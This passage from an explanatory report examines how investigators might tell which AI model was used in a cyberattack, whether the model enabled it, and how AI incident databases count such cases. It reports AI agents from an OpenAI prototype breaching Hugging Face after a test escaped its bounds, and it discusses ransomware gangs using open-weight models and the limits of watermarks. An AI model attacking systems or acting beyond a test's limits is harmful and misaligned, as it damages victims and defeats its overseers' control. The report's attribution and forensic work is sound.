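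Developers could make identification easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model produces. A company that runs a closed model can add one as the model generates each answer. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its watermark has to be part of the weights, and later fine-tuning can weaken it. Zhao and colleagues also point out that watermarks don't fit well with the strict formats agents use to operate tools. An essay allows thousands of choices between equally good words, but a computer command may have only one correct form. Watermarks also wouldn't help identify models that people have already downloaded without one.

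| Method | What investigators need | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' logs | Cooperation from every closed developer, and something specific to search for | No published success rate |
| Name and writing style | Traces from a decoy | About 90% among 15 models |
| Writing style alone | Traces from a decoy | 36% to 54% among 15 models |
| Code style | Code left on the victim's computers | Over 95% among five related models |
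| Awkward inputs | A running copy of the attacker's agent | 96% |
| Answer probabilities | A running copy of the attacker's model | 22 of 22 parents |
| Comparison of weights | The attacker's model files | 13 of 13 parents |
| Watermark | Enough of the model's output, and the developer's key | Depends on the watermark and later fine-tuning |

The methods that need the attacker's model have the best results, but investigators can use them only after finding the attacker.

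### Would the attack have worked without the model?

Even if investigators establish that a ransomware gang used a particular open-weight model, they would still need to determine whether the model enabled the attack or only helped with it.

Investigators could learn more about whether the model mattered by repeating the attack on an isolated copy of the victim's systems as they were on the day. They would identify the tasks the model performed, such as writing an exploit or finding a route through the network, then attempt those tasks using different tools but the same starting information, time and money. One set of attempts would use the gang's model and agent framework. Others would use a different open-weight model available at the time, a closed model with its normal safeguards on, and ordinary hacking software without a language model. People with roughly the gang's skills would need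 to take part, because a security expert could succeed with almost any tool.

| Result of the repeated attempts | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the gang's model succeeds | This model's release probably enabled the attack |
| Other open-weight models succeed as often | Open weights may have enabled the attack, but this particular release added little |
| A closed model succeeds as often with its safeguards on | AI may have enabled the attack, but published weights probably did not |
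| Older software succeeds as often and as quickly | AI was a convenience |
| Older software succeeds, but takes weeks | AI mattered if the gang had only days |
| Nothing succeeds, including the gang's model | The copy is missing something, or people did the crucial work |

The results would usually be differences in success rates rather than a clear yes or no. Suppose the attack succeeds in 30% of attempts with the gang's model and 10% with older software. Of every 30 successes with the model, about 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the gang needed more than the older software is:

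*(30 − 10) ÷ 30 = 67%*

Now suppose a closed model with its safeguards on succeeds in 25% of attempts. By the same calculation, the chance that the gang needed the open-weight model is only 17%. If investigators are just 50% sure the gang used that model, as in the example with five models, the figure falls to about 8%. In this invented case, the attack probably needed AI but would probably have succeeded without the published weights. The calculation assumes that any attack that works with the alternative would also work with the gang's model.

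Reliable rates would require many attempts, since ten attempts with each tool can reveal only a very large difference. Newer models may also have been trained on accounts of the attack, which would give them an unfair advantage. Open weights help because investigators can run exactly the same version of a model years later, while a company may have withdrawn or altered a closed one. OpenAI has locked away the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so outsiders can't repeat the attack with it. Any such experiment would also need to be very well isolated, because the Hugging Face breach itself began as a test.

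The test also can't show whether the gang would have tried without the model, or hired somebody instead. Investigators would need ordinary evidence for that, such as the gang's messages and its earlier failures. Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind for a real attack, although Irregular's scenarios based on past incidents are fairly close.

In the Hugging Face case, AI clearly made the difference in one sense, since nobody had planned to attack the company. It is less clear whether human hackers could have done the same thing. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the agents' path "familiar" and says its products already watch for the kinds of behaviour involved. Hugging Face thinks the agents' advantage was that they could try many approaches and quickly replace the ones that failed. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions led nowhere, as Forlini (2026) reports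 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Those actions took place over about four and a half days, at an average of nearly three a minute. At an invented rate of one action a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 37 working days to match them. Eight people could do it in a week if they were skilled enough to find the same previously unknown flaws. A state could assemble such a team without much trouble. A small gang might well attack only if it had a model that could do the same work.

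### How incident databases decide that AI was involved

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor source for a count of attacks enabled by open-weight models, because their rules for including an incident are much looser than the test described above. The rules are loose partly because the databases were designed to cover every kind of harm from AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, human rights, property, communities or the environment, or can be disruption of critical infrastructure. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it a hazard. Its incident monitor finds cases by automatically collecting and sorting news stories, so an entry depends on what journalists reported.

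The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies on reports that people submit and editors review. It covers "alleged" harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated", and its entries name the system's alleged developer and user. A third collection, AIAAIC, is broader still and includes controversies about AI, algorithms and automation.

The OECD's definition is the stricter of the first two because it requires AI to have led to the harm. But the definition includes harm that AI led to "indirectly", which could cover a great deal, and neither database requires editors to show that the harm would not have happened without AI. The two definitions would probably apply to some familiar cases as follows.

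| Case | OECD definition | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Incident | Incident |
| A ransomware attack in which a model only polished the emails | Arguably an incident | Incident |
| PromptLock, the university prototype | At most a hazard | Possibly a near miss |
| The November 2026 outages | Incident only if AI led to a failure | Possible entry if a report blames AI |

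These rules make sense for finding patterns and warning people early. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified on 16 July, when nobody knew which model was responsible, and waiting for proof would have delayed a useful warning. The attack on Taiwan's government can also appear in a database even though its model remains unidentified. But the total could rise because there is more reporting on AI, or because more attackers use it for routine work, even if AI isn't enabling more attacks.

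Counting only the cases with an identified model would understate the share of attacks that used open-weight models, because closed models are easier to identify. Suppose a database lists 100 attacks, half with closed models and half with open-weight ones. If investigators identify the model in half of the closed cases but only a fifth of the open-weight ones, they will count 25 attacks with closed models and ten with open-weight ones. Open-weight models will seem to account for 29% of attacks instead of 50%. A database could reduce the confusion by listing the unidentified cases separately and recording how investigators identified the model in the others, along with any evidence of whether the attack would have failed without the model.
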